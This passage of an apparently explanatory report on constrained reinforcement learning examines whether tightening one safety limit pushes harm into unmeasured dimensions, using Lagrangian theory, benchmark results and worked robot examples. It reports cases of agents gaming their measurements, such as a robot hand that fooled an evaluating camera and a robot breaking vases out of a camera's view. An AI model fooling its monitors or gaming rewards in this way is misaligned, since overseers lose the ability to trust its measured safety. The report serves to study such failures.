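# Does tightening one safety constraint push harm into unconstrained dimensions?

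## How an agent is trained under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a simulated room, a road or a conversation. A formula scores what the agent does, and a learning algorithm alters the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score usually measures progress on a task and may leave out the damage the agent does along the way, so engineers often score damage separately and set a limit on that score. Training under such a limit is called constrained reinforcement learning.

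The ceiling covers only the harm that someone chose to measure. When an agent has to reduce one kind of harm, the changes in its behaviour may raise, lower or not affect another kind. The effect depends partly on how the training works, which takes only a few formulas to describe.

### Reward, cost and the limit

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. For each state of the environment it gives a probability to each available action, so a policy can be partly random. At every time step t the agent takes an action aₜ in a state sₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), a number that scores progress on the task. The measure of a policy is its expected total reward:

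J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is the average over all randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many experiments leave γ out when they report results and add up the reward over one attempt, called an episode.

A cost is a second number, c(sₜ, aₜ), that scores one kind of harm. It might be 1 whenever a robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. The expected cumulative cost, J_C(π), has the same form as J(π) with c in place of r. Reward and cost stay in separate accounts, and the designer's problem is then to

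maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the cost limit, and tightening the limit means lowering d. A sequential decision problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman laid out the theory in 1999, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied it to policies built from large neural networks. A designer concerned about several kinds of harm can give each its own cost function and limit. Each limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so one episode can exceed it if lower-cost episodes offset the excess.

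A limit lets the designer set an acceptable level of cost directly, whereas a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost may be too small to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car can profit from driving recklessly even after paying the fines. If the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, the training procedure can raise the fine until the car meets that rate. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about a robot with a penalty of −100 for a collision, which may still collide if doing so leads to a reward that outweighs the penalty.

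Ray, Achiam and Amodei make a more general form of this objection in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the OpenAI release. They argue that nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce a given level of safety, so the designer has to guess one, train the agent and check the result. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which further reductions in the measured harm make no useful difference. A limit expresses that point, while a penalty does not. The designer still has to choose the limit d and decide what counts as a cost.

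### The Lagrangian and the training loop

Most learning algorithms can maximise a reward but have no means of respecting a limit. The usual remedy is to fold the limit into the objective with an adjustable weight λ, the multiplier, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

This expression is the Lagrangian. While λ is held fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L also maximises expected reward with r − λc in place of r. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls r − λc the penalised reward. Any standard algorithm can train on it.

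The remaining step is to choose λ. For a policy that respects the limit, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as J. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward that the limit permits, for any λ. The right λ makes this bound as low as possible. In a CMDP, the lowest bound equals the best permitted reward if some policy keeps its cost strictly under the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives this equality as the reason the method reaches the optimal policy as the amount of data goes to infinity.

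In practice nobody solves for λ first. Primal-dual training updates the policy and the multiplier together, in a loop:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the cost at every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode, which gives an estimate of J_C(π).
3. Adjust the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η sets the size of the step. If cost is over the limit, λ goes up; if cost is under, λ comes down, though never below zero.
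4. Update the policy with a standard algorithm on the penalised reward r − λc, and go back to the beginning.

A common choice for the last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The combination is called PPO-Lagrangian. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of benchmark tasks, starts it with λ at 0 and η at 3, and counts cost per time step. An agent that incurs a cost of 100 in a 1,000-step episode, against a limit of 25, exceeds the limit by 0.075 per step, so a single update raises λ from 0 to 0.225. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting λ or a large η may leave the agent with little reward, while small values may lead it to break the limit.

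The same setup applies to language models. The language model is the policy, a reward model (a second model trained on human judgements) scores how helpful its answers are, and a cost model scores how harmful they are. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the same Lagrangian with the sign reversed, so that a safety score has to stay above a threshold. Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training much as the loop above does.

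### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a courier robot can take two routes. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 and has an expected cost of 4, while the detour earns 2 and has no cost. If expected cost is limited to d = 1, the robot can take the shortcut at most a quarter of the time. Its best policy is to take it that often, for an expected reward of 4. If the limit is lowered to 0.5, the robot can take the shortcut only an eighth of the time, and its expected reward falls to 3. Tightening the limit in this example therefore reduces expected reward by 2 for each unit of cost.

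The Lagrangian gives the same number. At λ = 2 the penalised reward of the short cut is 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, the same as the detour's. The short cut scores higher at any lower λ, and the detour at any higher λ. The best policy is a mixture of the two, which is why the definition of a policy has to allow for chance. The example also suggests why training can be unstable, since a small change in λ across 2 switches the favoured route. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes runs in which the cost and the multiplier oscillate throughout training.

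The courier result holds in general. At the optimum, λ equals the reward lost per unit when the designer lowers the limit slightly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls λ a shadow price, the economists' term for the value of one more unit of a scarce resource, which here is permitted harm.

A limit is binding if the best policy would exceed it without the constraint, and slack otherwise. If the courier's limit were 6, it would be slack, because the courier could take the short cut every time at a cost of 4. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, derives a rule that covers both cases, called complementary slackness. At the optimum, λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0, so either the multiplier λ is zero or the cost equals the limit. When the limit is slack, λ is zero. Lowering the courier's limit from 6 to 5 changes nothing, because the best policy already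 complies. Tightening a limit that stays slack therefore cannot move harm anywhere, because the best policy stays the same. If no policy can meet the limit, the training loop keeps raising λ without end.

When a limit is binding, each further tightening of the same size usually loses more reward than the last. An optimal agent first makes the safety improvements that lose the least reward, so later improvements of the same size lose more. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's analysis, tightening a limit by some amount loses at least λ times that amount of reward, and loosening it by the same amount gains at most that much. Tomilin and colleagues saw the same asymmetry when they trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained.

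### The standard test tasks

Most experiments on this kind of training use simulated robots. In Safety Gym, a suite that Ray and colleagues built, the robot is a simple sliding body, a small wheeled car or a four-legged walker that moves across a cluttered floor. In the Goal task it has to reach one target position after another; in the other tasks it presses buttons or pushes a box. The floor also contains hazards (circles the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. By default, each kind of unsafe contact that the designer has chosen to penalise adds 1 to the cost for every time step it lasts. The layout changes at random from episode to episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path.

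CRAX, the 2026 suite, runs on graphics processors and adds more unusual tasks, such as a humanoid that must move forward under a low ceiling and a six-legged machine that must walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. The usual limit is a cost of 25 per episode. In one pair of episodes that Tomilin and colleagues plotted, an agent without a limit drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent with a limit avoided most of them and reached 31.

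Their results for the Goal task also test the argument for limits. The fixed penalty below has a weight of 1 at every level of difficulty, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight to meet the limit of 25.

| Training method | Level 1: reward / cost | Level 2: reward / cost | Level 3: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, cost ignored | 36.6 / 100.4 | 30.0 / 97.3 | 25.7 / 192.7 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 27.1 / 10.2 | 23.5 / 50.2 | 14.8 / 87.5 |
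| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 / 24.9 | 16.7 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 18.8 |

The same penalty was too harsh on the easiest level, where the agent gave up reward to be safer than the limit required, and far too weak on the other two. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all three levels but was far from optimal. On level 2 it left most of its allowance unused, while another constrained method, FOCOPS, earned a reward of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. That reward is also well above what PPO earned with no limit, so the unconstrained agent had not found the best policy either. The theory of prices describes optimal policies, and a trained agent's policy may not be close to optimal.

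Some limits in these tasks are also slack. On the easiest level of the low-ceiling task, PPO was trained without regard to cost and still ended at a cost of 20.2, below the limit of 25.

On the first constrained level of Safety Gym's Goal task, a single vase stands among the hazards, and the robot is not penalized for hitting it. The same is true of a pillar in the Push task. Outside the laboratory, such gaps arise by accident. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the standard criticism that people who write safety specifications by hand will leave out some unsafe behaviours, and they answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions. VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* gives the example of a car that is told only to avoid collisions and could spend all day two centimetres from the cars around it.

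Raising the multiplier λ does not protect against a harm that has no cost function, because that harm has no term of its own in r − λc. A robot that steers farther from a hazard has to drive somewhere else, and there may or may not be a vase in its new path. This report asks how tightening the limit on one harm affects the harms that have no limit.

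## What it means for harm to move elsewhere

An unconstrained harm can already be large before anyone tightens a constraint on something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described how this happens in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

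Optimisation pushes an unscored variable to an extreme when that variable is linked to a scored one. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded only for parcels delivered per hour. If the loudest motor setting delivers one extra parcel in a thousand, an optimiser will choose it however loud it is, because the reward doesn't include a penalty for noise. If noise had no effect on speed, the reward would favour neither loud nor quiet settings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) likewise warns that an agent may cause major disruption to its surroundings for a tiny advantage on its task.

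The robot in Russell's example makes noise because of its reward, and would do so even if no safety limit had ever existed. This is omission, meaning unpenalised harm that the reward drives whether or not anyone tightens a limit. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, cites the remark in the same sense, to support the claim that agents pursue the rewards people specify at the expense of variables that people left out. Theorists have since worked out conditions under which such neglect leaves people worse off. Displacement means that tightening the limit on one harm causes another to rise, and evidence of omission does not establish it.

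### Comparing two limits

To look for displacement, an experimenter trains the same agent, with the same reward and the same amount of training, at two values of one cost limit, and measures the unpenalised harm at both. Write H(π) for the expected amount of that harm per episode under a policy π. If training produces π_loose at the higher limit and π_tight at the lower one, then

displacement = H(π_tight) − H(π_loose)

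A positive number means that the tighter limit raised the unpenalised harm, and a negative number means that it lowered it. Dividing by the amount of constrained harm removed gives the displacement rate:

displacement rate = [H(π_tight) − H(π_loose)] / [J_C(π_loose) − J_C(π_tight)]

The denominator is the drop in cost rather than the drop in the limit, because a trained agent's cost may stay below the limit, as it did for one of Tomilin and colleagues' agents.

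Omission needs another baseline. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests judging an agent's effects against those of a very passive policy, such as a robot that stands still. If π_null is the passive policy and π_free is the policy the agent learns with no limit, omission is H(π_free) − H(π_null). If the looser setting in the displacement comparison is also no limit, omission and displacement add up to the unpenalised harm the tightly limited agent causes beyond the passive baseline.

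Comparing two training runs is better than watching one agent before and after a change of limit, since the agent also changes with practice. Agents with equal training may still differ in skill. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how agents that must avoid rare, catastrophic violations tend to explore cautiously, settle on poor policies and sometimes fail at the task. An agent may then do more unpenalised harm under a tight limit simply because it has learned less. That increase is displacement, since the limit caused it, but longer training might remove it, so the experimenter should check whether it persists.

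*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) presents agents whose limits a user can change after training, within a range chosen beforehand. An experimenter could run one such agent at two limits and count the unpenalised harm at each, without training a second agent.

Counting side effects takes some care. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that side effects often leave the agent free to finish its task, which makes them hard to identify at design time. They therefore won't show up in the reward record, and someone has to measure them separately. Some are also rare, as in the paper's example of a robot that sometimes slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in only 20% of its slips. If the robot slips once in ten episodes, it scratches the wall in about two episodes out of a hundred, so ten episodes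 at each limit would probably show no scratches at either.

### One cleaning robot, four outcomes

Google Research's *Bringing precision to AI safety* (2016) discusses how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to clean faster. Suppose such a robot earns a reward of 1 for every room it cleans, and a camera adds 1 to its cost for every vase it sees the robot break. Water on the floor affects neither the reward nor the cost. The owner lowers the limit from 1 broken vase per shift to 0.2 and retrains the robot. The invented figures below show four possible outcomes. Each cell gives the average per shift at the looser limit, then at the tighter one.

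| What the robot does under the tighter limit | Rooms cleaned | Vases recorded | Vases broken | Splashes | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts splashing water | 10 → 9 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 0 → 6 | Displacement |
| Splashes as it always did | 10 → 9 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 6 → 6 | Omission |
| Slows down | 10 → 6 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 0 → 0 | Loss of performance |
| Breaks vases out of the camera's view | 10 → 9 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 → 0 | Measurement gap |

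The robot that starts splashing dusted the shelves with its arm under the old vase limit and rinses them from a distance under the new one. It breaks 0.8 fewer vases and makes 6 more splashes, a displacement rate of 7.5 splashes per vase saved. Under the new limit, it and the robot that always splashed both clean 9 rooms, break 0.2 vases and leave 6 splashes, so only their results under the old limit distinguish them. The difference matters to the owner because restoring the old limit would stop the first robot's splashing but not the second's. If a robot's splashes rose from 4 to 6, tightening the limit would account for only 2 of the 6.

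Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that an agent may satisfy all its safety constraints while exploiting a faulty reward. One example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for visible cleanliness and hides the trash. If the robot hid just as much trash under the looser vase limit, then tightening that limit did not cause the hiding.

Most designers expect tightening a constraint to slow the agent down. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) tests agents on a small grid with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. The agent should take a longer path around the vase. If the grid holds nothing else that the agent could damage, protecting the vase only adds steps. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) measures this kind of performance loss directly.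 It scores each training method by the percentage drop in cost for each 1% drop in reward, relative to an agent trained without constraints. Since the score contains only reward and cost, the robot that starts splashing and the one that always splashed would get the same score.

Harm per shift can also fall just because the robot does less work. Suppose it makes 5 splashes while cleaning 10 rooms in a shift under the old limit, and 4 while cleaning 5 rooms under the new one. Splashes per shift have fallen, so by the definition above there is no displacement. But an owner who still needs 10 clean rooms will need two shifts, with 8 splashes in total. An experiment should therefore report unpenalised harm per unit of work as well as per episode.

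The robot that breaks vases out of view has a measurement gap, because recorded breakage falls and actual breakage does not. To detect the gap, someone has to count the broken vases by hand at both limits and keep that count out of training, so that the robot cannot learn to fool it. Training can produce such a gap, as it did with a robot hand that Nay describes. The hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and a human evaluator watching through a camera supplied the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The fault there was in the reward, but a camera that watches for broken vases can be fooled in the same way.

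Lowering a limit makes the agent safer only to the extent that the measured cost tracks the real one. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this condition for a shield, a filter that replaces any action whose estimated cost is above a threshold. When the threshold is lowered, replacing an action does not increase predicted risk, and usually reduces it, as long as the cost estimator ranks actions by their real risk to within a bounded error. An estimator that rated hidden breakages as safe would fail that condition, and the shield could steer the robot towards them.

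A measurement gap also distorts the displacement rate. If the robot made 6 more splashes while the camera recorded 0.8 fewer broken vases, the rate would appear to be 7.5. But if a hand count showed that breakages had fallen by only 0.4, the true rate would be 15.

A measurement gap, such as a vase broken behind a door, can resemble displacement because the harm goes unpenalised in both cases. The difference is whether the record matches the cost as its designer defined it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that has a rule against breaking white vases and then breaks a blue one. If the camera correctly counts white vases and the robot now breaks more blue ones than before, the designer has defined the cost too narrowly and the harm has moved. If the rule covers all vases but the camera misses the blue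 ones, there is a measurement gap and the designer needs a better camera.

### The argument that harm will move

Writers on AI safety argued that something like displacement could happen well before anyone set up the comparison above. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes an agent whose best option is X and whose designers add a penalty that rules X out. The agent's next-best option may be X′, the option most like X that does not trigger the penalty. The entry compares this with people who respond to a new law by barely complying with its wording, though it concedes that people are poor analogies for algorithms.

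The Arbital argument concerns a forbidden behaviour that comes back in a similar form. Displacement can involve a quite different harm, and the limit may only reduce the original behaviour without forbidding it. Adapted to the cleaning robot, the argument has six premises:

1. The vase limit binds, so the robot has to change its behaviour.
2. The robot optimises effectively, so training finds a high-reward policy among those that meet the limit.
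3. Another route to the reward exists, besides the one that breaks vases.
4. That route uses an unpenalised channel, meaning a way of affecting the world that neither the reward nor any cost covers. Here the channel is water.
5. The channel is harmful, and the new route does more of this harm than the old behaviour did.
6. Nothing else holds the robot back from the new route.

If all six hold, a designer should expect displacement. Each is open to doubt, and the designer can check several of them before training a robot under the new limit.

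Tightening a limit moves no harm if the limit stays slack, meaning that the agent would stay within it even if it weren't imposed. The limit on the easiest level of the low-ceiling task is slack, for example. Training the agent without a limit shows whether its cost exceeds the tighter of the two values. If it doesn't, both limits are slack.

Trained agents also fall short of the best policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that a learned policy need not maximise the criterion used to train it. A cautious robot may never try the hose and so never discover that rinsing is fast. This is a good reason not to predict displacement in a weak agent, but it becomes less persuasive as agents improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, quoted by Nay, found that more capable agents often score higher on a flawed reward, and lower on the true one, than less capable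 agents do. They varied the agents' capability and not a safety limit, so their finding is evidence about omission. It does suggest that stronger agents are more likely to find a high-scoring route that their designers overlooked.

Harm can also move when a system optimises poorly. *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the hypothetical example of an early chess program that plays badly and, for strange reasons, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, the program may throw the queen onto the left edge instead, because the patch leaves the cause of the behaviour in place.

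In a small enough world there may be no other route. In the Arbital entry's example of tic-tac-toe, a designer who makes a program avoid the centre square can check every remaining square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. Nobody could check every alternative in an office full of furniture, water and people. A comment on the LessWrong post describes a game that was already too complex to search this way. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to keep some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swaps, but according to the account quoted in the comment, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One design that exploited the new rules had a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow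 the fleet. The story shows that closing one route in a complicated system can leave others open, but it is weak evidence for displacement because the organisers changed the rules rather than just tightening one limit.

A tighter constraint pushes an agent into a harmful route only if that route scores higher on its objective than every harmless way of complying. Suppose the robot can clean 9 rooms a shift within the vase limit by rinsing, but only 6 by dusting carefully. An effective optimiser will rinse and wet the floor. If the owner fits a softer brush that raises careful dusting to 9.5 rooms, the same optimiser will dust, and the floor will stay dry. People who worry about displacement can easily forget this condition because they tend to picture the harmful alternative rather than the harmless one.

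Whether the channel is harmful depends on where the robot works. Water may dry without trace on tile but ruin parquet. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe. Every reward function leaves something out, and the omission matters only if some policy that scores best under the specification is unacceptable to the people it affects. The vase robot's specification does not mention water, but that gap is harmless if the robot has no water tank. They also note that an unexpected strategy may be acceptable, so a change in the robot's behaviour after the owner tightens a limit is not by itself evidence of harm.

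Even when a harmful policy scores best, something outside the specification may stop the agent from using it. Sienicki and Sienicki mention permissions and other safeguards that could prevent an agent from selecting or carrying out such a policy. For example, the owner could lock the tap. The task may also discourage the harm, for instance if wet floors make the robot's wheels slip, so that it cleans fewer rooms.

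What the agent has learned from earlier corrections may also restrain it, though less obviously. The LessWrong post proposes giving a robot separate rules against breaking white, blue and red vases, and having it infer that it should not break vases at all. One commenter thought it unrealistic to worry that a robot forbidden to break white vases would break blue ones, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break other things. Another argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Someone replied that the simpler rule is sometimes wrong. If people press a button to deliver reward, "reward comes from the button" may be a simpler explanation of the evidence than any description of what those people want. The post's author later wrote,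 without giving reasons, that they no longer really agreed with it.

The commenters disagree partly about what a particular agent has learned, which an experiment can settle. Researchers could put a robot trained only to avoid breaking white vases in a room of blue ones, then compare how many it breaks with how many a robot without that training breaks.

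## When tightening one limit raises another harm: the calculation

The example of a delivery robot with three routes shows how tightening a limit on one harm can increase another, and by how much. Its designer limits the expected number of collisions per trip. The robot can also obstruct a pavement, but neither the reward nor any limit covers this. All figures below are averages per trip.

| Route | Reward | Collisions | Obstructions |
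|---|---|---|---|
| A, through a crowded square | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, along a narrow pavement | 8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| C, around the edge of town | 5 | 0 | 0 |

At a limit of d = 0.5, the robot takes route A every time. At d = 0.3, it has to replace some of those trips. Replacing half of them with route B lowers collisions to 0.3 and earns an average reward of 9. Replacing 40% of them with route C lowers collisions by the same amount but earns only 8, so an optimal robot chooses B and starts to use the pavement.

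| Limit d | Best mix of routes | Reward | Obstructions | Reward lost per unit of further tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | half A, half B | 9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | all B | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.05 | half B, half C | 6.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 0 | all C | 5 | 0 | no further tightening possible |

As the limit tightens from 0.5 to 0.1, the robot swaps trips on A for trips on B. Each swap loses 2 units of reward and removes 0.4 collisions, so the robot loses 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 units of reward per collision avoided. Each swap also adds one obstruction, so the displacement rate is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 obstructions per collision avoided. Below 0.1, the robot swaps trips on B for trips on C. Each swap now loses 3 units of reward and removes only 0.1 collisions, which raises the loss to 30 units per collision avoided. The displacement rate becomes −10 because the robot is leaving the pavement,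 which reduces obstructions.

Testing two limits is not enough to rule out displacement. An experimenter who tested only 0.5 and 0 would find none, since the robot obstructs nobody at either limit. Comparing 0.3 with 0.05 would also show no difference in obstruction. But at a limit of 0.1, the robot obstructs the pavement on every trip.

Whether the robot uses B depends on its other options. With only A and C available, it would earn 6 at a limit of 0.1. If B earned 6.1, the robot would take it on every trip at that limit. If B earned 5.9, the robot would never take it at any limit, so tightening the limit would not increase obstruction. A better harmless route would also help, as the softer brush did for the cleaning robot. If B earned 8 again and C earned more than 7.5, the robot would stay off the pavement altogether.

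If a designer used a fixed penalty instead of a limit, the robot would favor single routes over mixes. Route A scores highest when the penalty per collision is below 5, B when it is between 5 and 30, and C when it is above 30. Any penalty in the wide range from 5 to 30 therefore leads to B, which causes the most obstruction. At exactly 5, A and B tie, as the courier's two routes did at λ = 2, so no penalty makes the robot prefer an even mix of the two to either route alone. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do so.

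### Why the other harm has no regular pattern

The reward in the second table falls faster as the limit tightens, as it usually does under a binding limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) supplies the proof. Given the best policies at two limits, say 0.5 and 0.1, some policy takes each action in each situation exactly as often as an even mix of the two would. Its expected cost is 0.3 and its reward is the average of their rewards, so the best policy at a limit of 0.3 earns at least that much. The graph of best reward against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and the reward lost per unit of tightening can only stay level or rise as the limit comes down.

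Boyd and Vandenberghe show that tightening a limit reduces the reward by at least the old multiplier times the size of the tightening. A lemma in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that the loss is at most the new multiplier times the same amount. When the robot's limit falls from 0.3 to 0.05, these bounds are 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, and the actual loss is 2.5.

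Neither result applies to obstruction. Both depend on the robot choosing the highest reward available at each limit, whereas obstruction is a side effect of whichever routes earn the most. With more routes available, obstruction could rise, fall and rise again as the limit tightens. A designer therefore cannot predict whether an unpenalised harm will rise or fall from how much reward each further tightening removes, or from how fast that amount is growing.

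The behaviour still changes in an orderly way. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. With one limit, some optimal policy takes a fixed action in every state except one, where it chooses at random between two actions. As the limit moves within a certain range, only the odds of that choice need to change. The delivery robot makes only one decision, so its random choice is between A and B or between B and C. In a longer task, it might randomise at one junction out of hundreds. For several limits, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves for long-run averages that the agent never has to randomise in more states than there are limits.

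In such a problem, the agent moves gradually from one non-random policy to another within each range, and expected collisions and expected obstructions both change linearly. The displacement rate is therefore the extra obstruction expected under the new policy divided by the collisions avoided. It stays constant until the agent no longer uses the old policy, and then its size or sign can change abruptly, as it does for the robot at 0.1.

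Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that a constrained problem may have several optimal policies. These policies can differ in the harm they cause outside the constraint. Suppose a fourth route had the same reward and collision figures as B but caused no obstruction. The two routes would then be tied, and at a limit of 0.1 the robot might obstruct the pavement on every trip, on some trips or never. A designer who noticed the tie could choose the fourth route and avoid all of the displacement without losing any reward.

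### A formula for small changes

Much of what a robot controls, such as its speed or its distance from a wall, varies continuously. For smooth problems of this kind there is a formula for the effect of a slightly tighter limit. Let x be a list of numbers that describes the robot's behaviour. The reward is f(x), the constrained harm is g(x) and the unpenalised harm is h(x). The robot's problem is to

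maximise f(x) subject to g(x) = d.

The equals sign is appropriate when the limit binds, because the best behaviour then uses the whole allowance.

The formula also uses gradients and a matrix, M. The gradient ∇g lists the rates at which g rises as each number in x rises, and ∇f and ∇h are the same lists for f and h. A dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. M is the negative of the Hessian (the square table of second derivatives) of the Lagrangian f(x) − λ(g(x) − d). It measures how quickly the benefit of further changes in behaviour falls. M is positive definite, which means the Lagrangian curves downwards in every direction from the optimum. Multiplying a small change in the robot's incentives by the inverse of M, written M⁻¹, gives the resulting change in behaviour.

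The derivation takes four steps.

1. At the optimum, ∇f = λ∇g. Any small change in behaviour that raises the reward also raises the constrained harm, at a rate of λ units of reward per unit of harm.
2. When d changes a little, x and λ both adjust so that this equation keeps holding. Differentiating it gives M(dx/dd) = −(dλ/dd)∇g, so behaviour changes in the direction M⁻¹∇g.
3. The constrained harm has to stay equal to the limit, so ∇g·(dx/dd) = 1. This fixes the size of the change: −dλ/dd = 1/(∇g·M⁻¹∇g).
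4. The unpenalised harm changes by ∇h·(dx/dd). Substituting the result of the first three steps gives

dh/dd = (∇h·M⁻¹∇g) / (∇g·M⁻¹∇g).

The denominator is always positive, because M is positive definite and ∇g is not zero. Tightening the limit means lowering d, so tightening raises the unpenalised harm exactly when the numerator ∇h·M⁻¹∇g is negative. The displacement rate is −dh/dd.

A tax gives the same formula more intuitively. If the robot is charged slightly more for each unit of the constrained harm, the denominator is how much that harm falls in response, and the numerator is how much the unpenalised harm falls. A negative numerator means that the unpenalised harm rises.

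*Nonlinear Programming Sensitivity Analysis Results Using Strong Second Order Assumptions* (Fiacco, 1978) sets out the general version for any number of constraints, and this is the simplest case. The theorem behind it requires that the functions have continuous second derivatives, the solution is a strict local optimum, every binding limit has a positive multiplier, and the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent. Under these conditions, the solution moves smoothly when a limit moves a little.

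### Substitutes and complements

Two numbers are enough to see the sign change. Let x₁ be the amount of fast driving, which causes collisions, and x₂ the amount of driving on pavements, which causes obstruction. Suppose the reward is

f = x₁ + x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂² + 2ρx₁x₂),

with g = x₁ and h = x₂. Both kinds of driving speed up deliveries, and each helps less the more of it the robot already does. The number ρ, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how one affects the usefulness of the other. In this case M has 1s on its diagonal and ρ in the other two places, and the formula gives

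dh/dd = −ρ.

For a given amount of fast driving x₁, the best amount of pavement driving is x₂ = 1 − ρx₁. Each unit of fast driving removed therefore adds ρ units of pavement driving, the same answer as before.

If ρ is positive, fast driving and pavement driving are what economists call substitutes, meaning that a robot gains more from using the pavement when it does less fast driving. With ρ = 0.5, a robot without a limit chooses 0.667 of each. Limiting fast driving to 0.4 raises pavement driving to 0.8. If ρ is negative, they are complements, as they would be if the robot used the pavement mainly to drive fast. Tightening the limit then reduces both harms. If ρ = 0, the two are independent. The table shows the effect of cutting fast driving by 40% in each case.

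| ρ | Relationship | Fast driving x₁ | Pavement driving x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | substitutes | 0.667 → 0.4 | 0.667 → 0.8 | 1.333 → 1.2 |
| 0 | independent | 1 → 0.6 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1.6 |
| −0.5 | complements | 2 → 1.2 | 2 → 1.6 | 4 → 2.8 |

If a unit of each kind of driving does equal damage, total harm falls even when the two kinds are substitutes. The robot does 0.267 fewer units of fast driving and 0.133 more of pavement driving, a displacement rate of 0.5. The tighter limit is still worth having, but a designer who counted only collisions would think it twice as effective as it is.

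A test for conflicting constraints that compared only the two gradients would find no conflict here, because ∇g is (1, 0) and ∇h is (0, 1), so neither harm depends directly on the other's variable. The harms are linked only through the reward, by M. To predict displacement, a designer needs to know whether one harmful behaviour becomes more useful when the robot does less of the other.

### When displacement outweighs the reduction

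In the example above the displacement rate can never reach 1, because ρ is always below 1. That is a result of giving both kinds of driving the same diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the returns to fast driving diminish four times as quickly as those to pavement driving:

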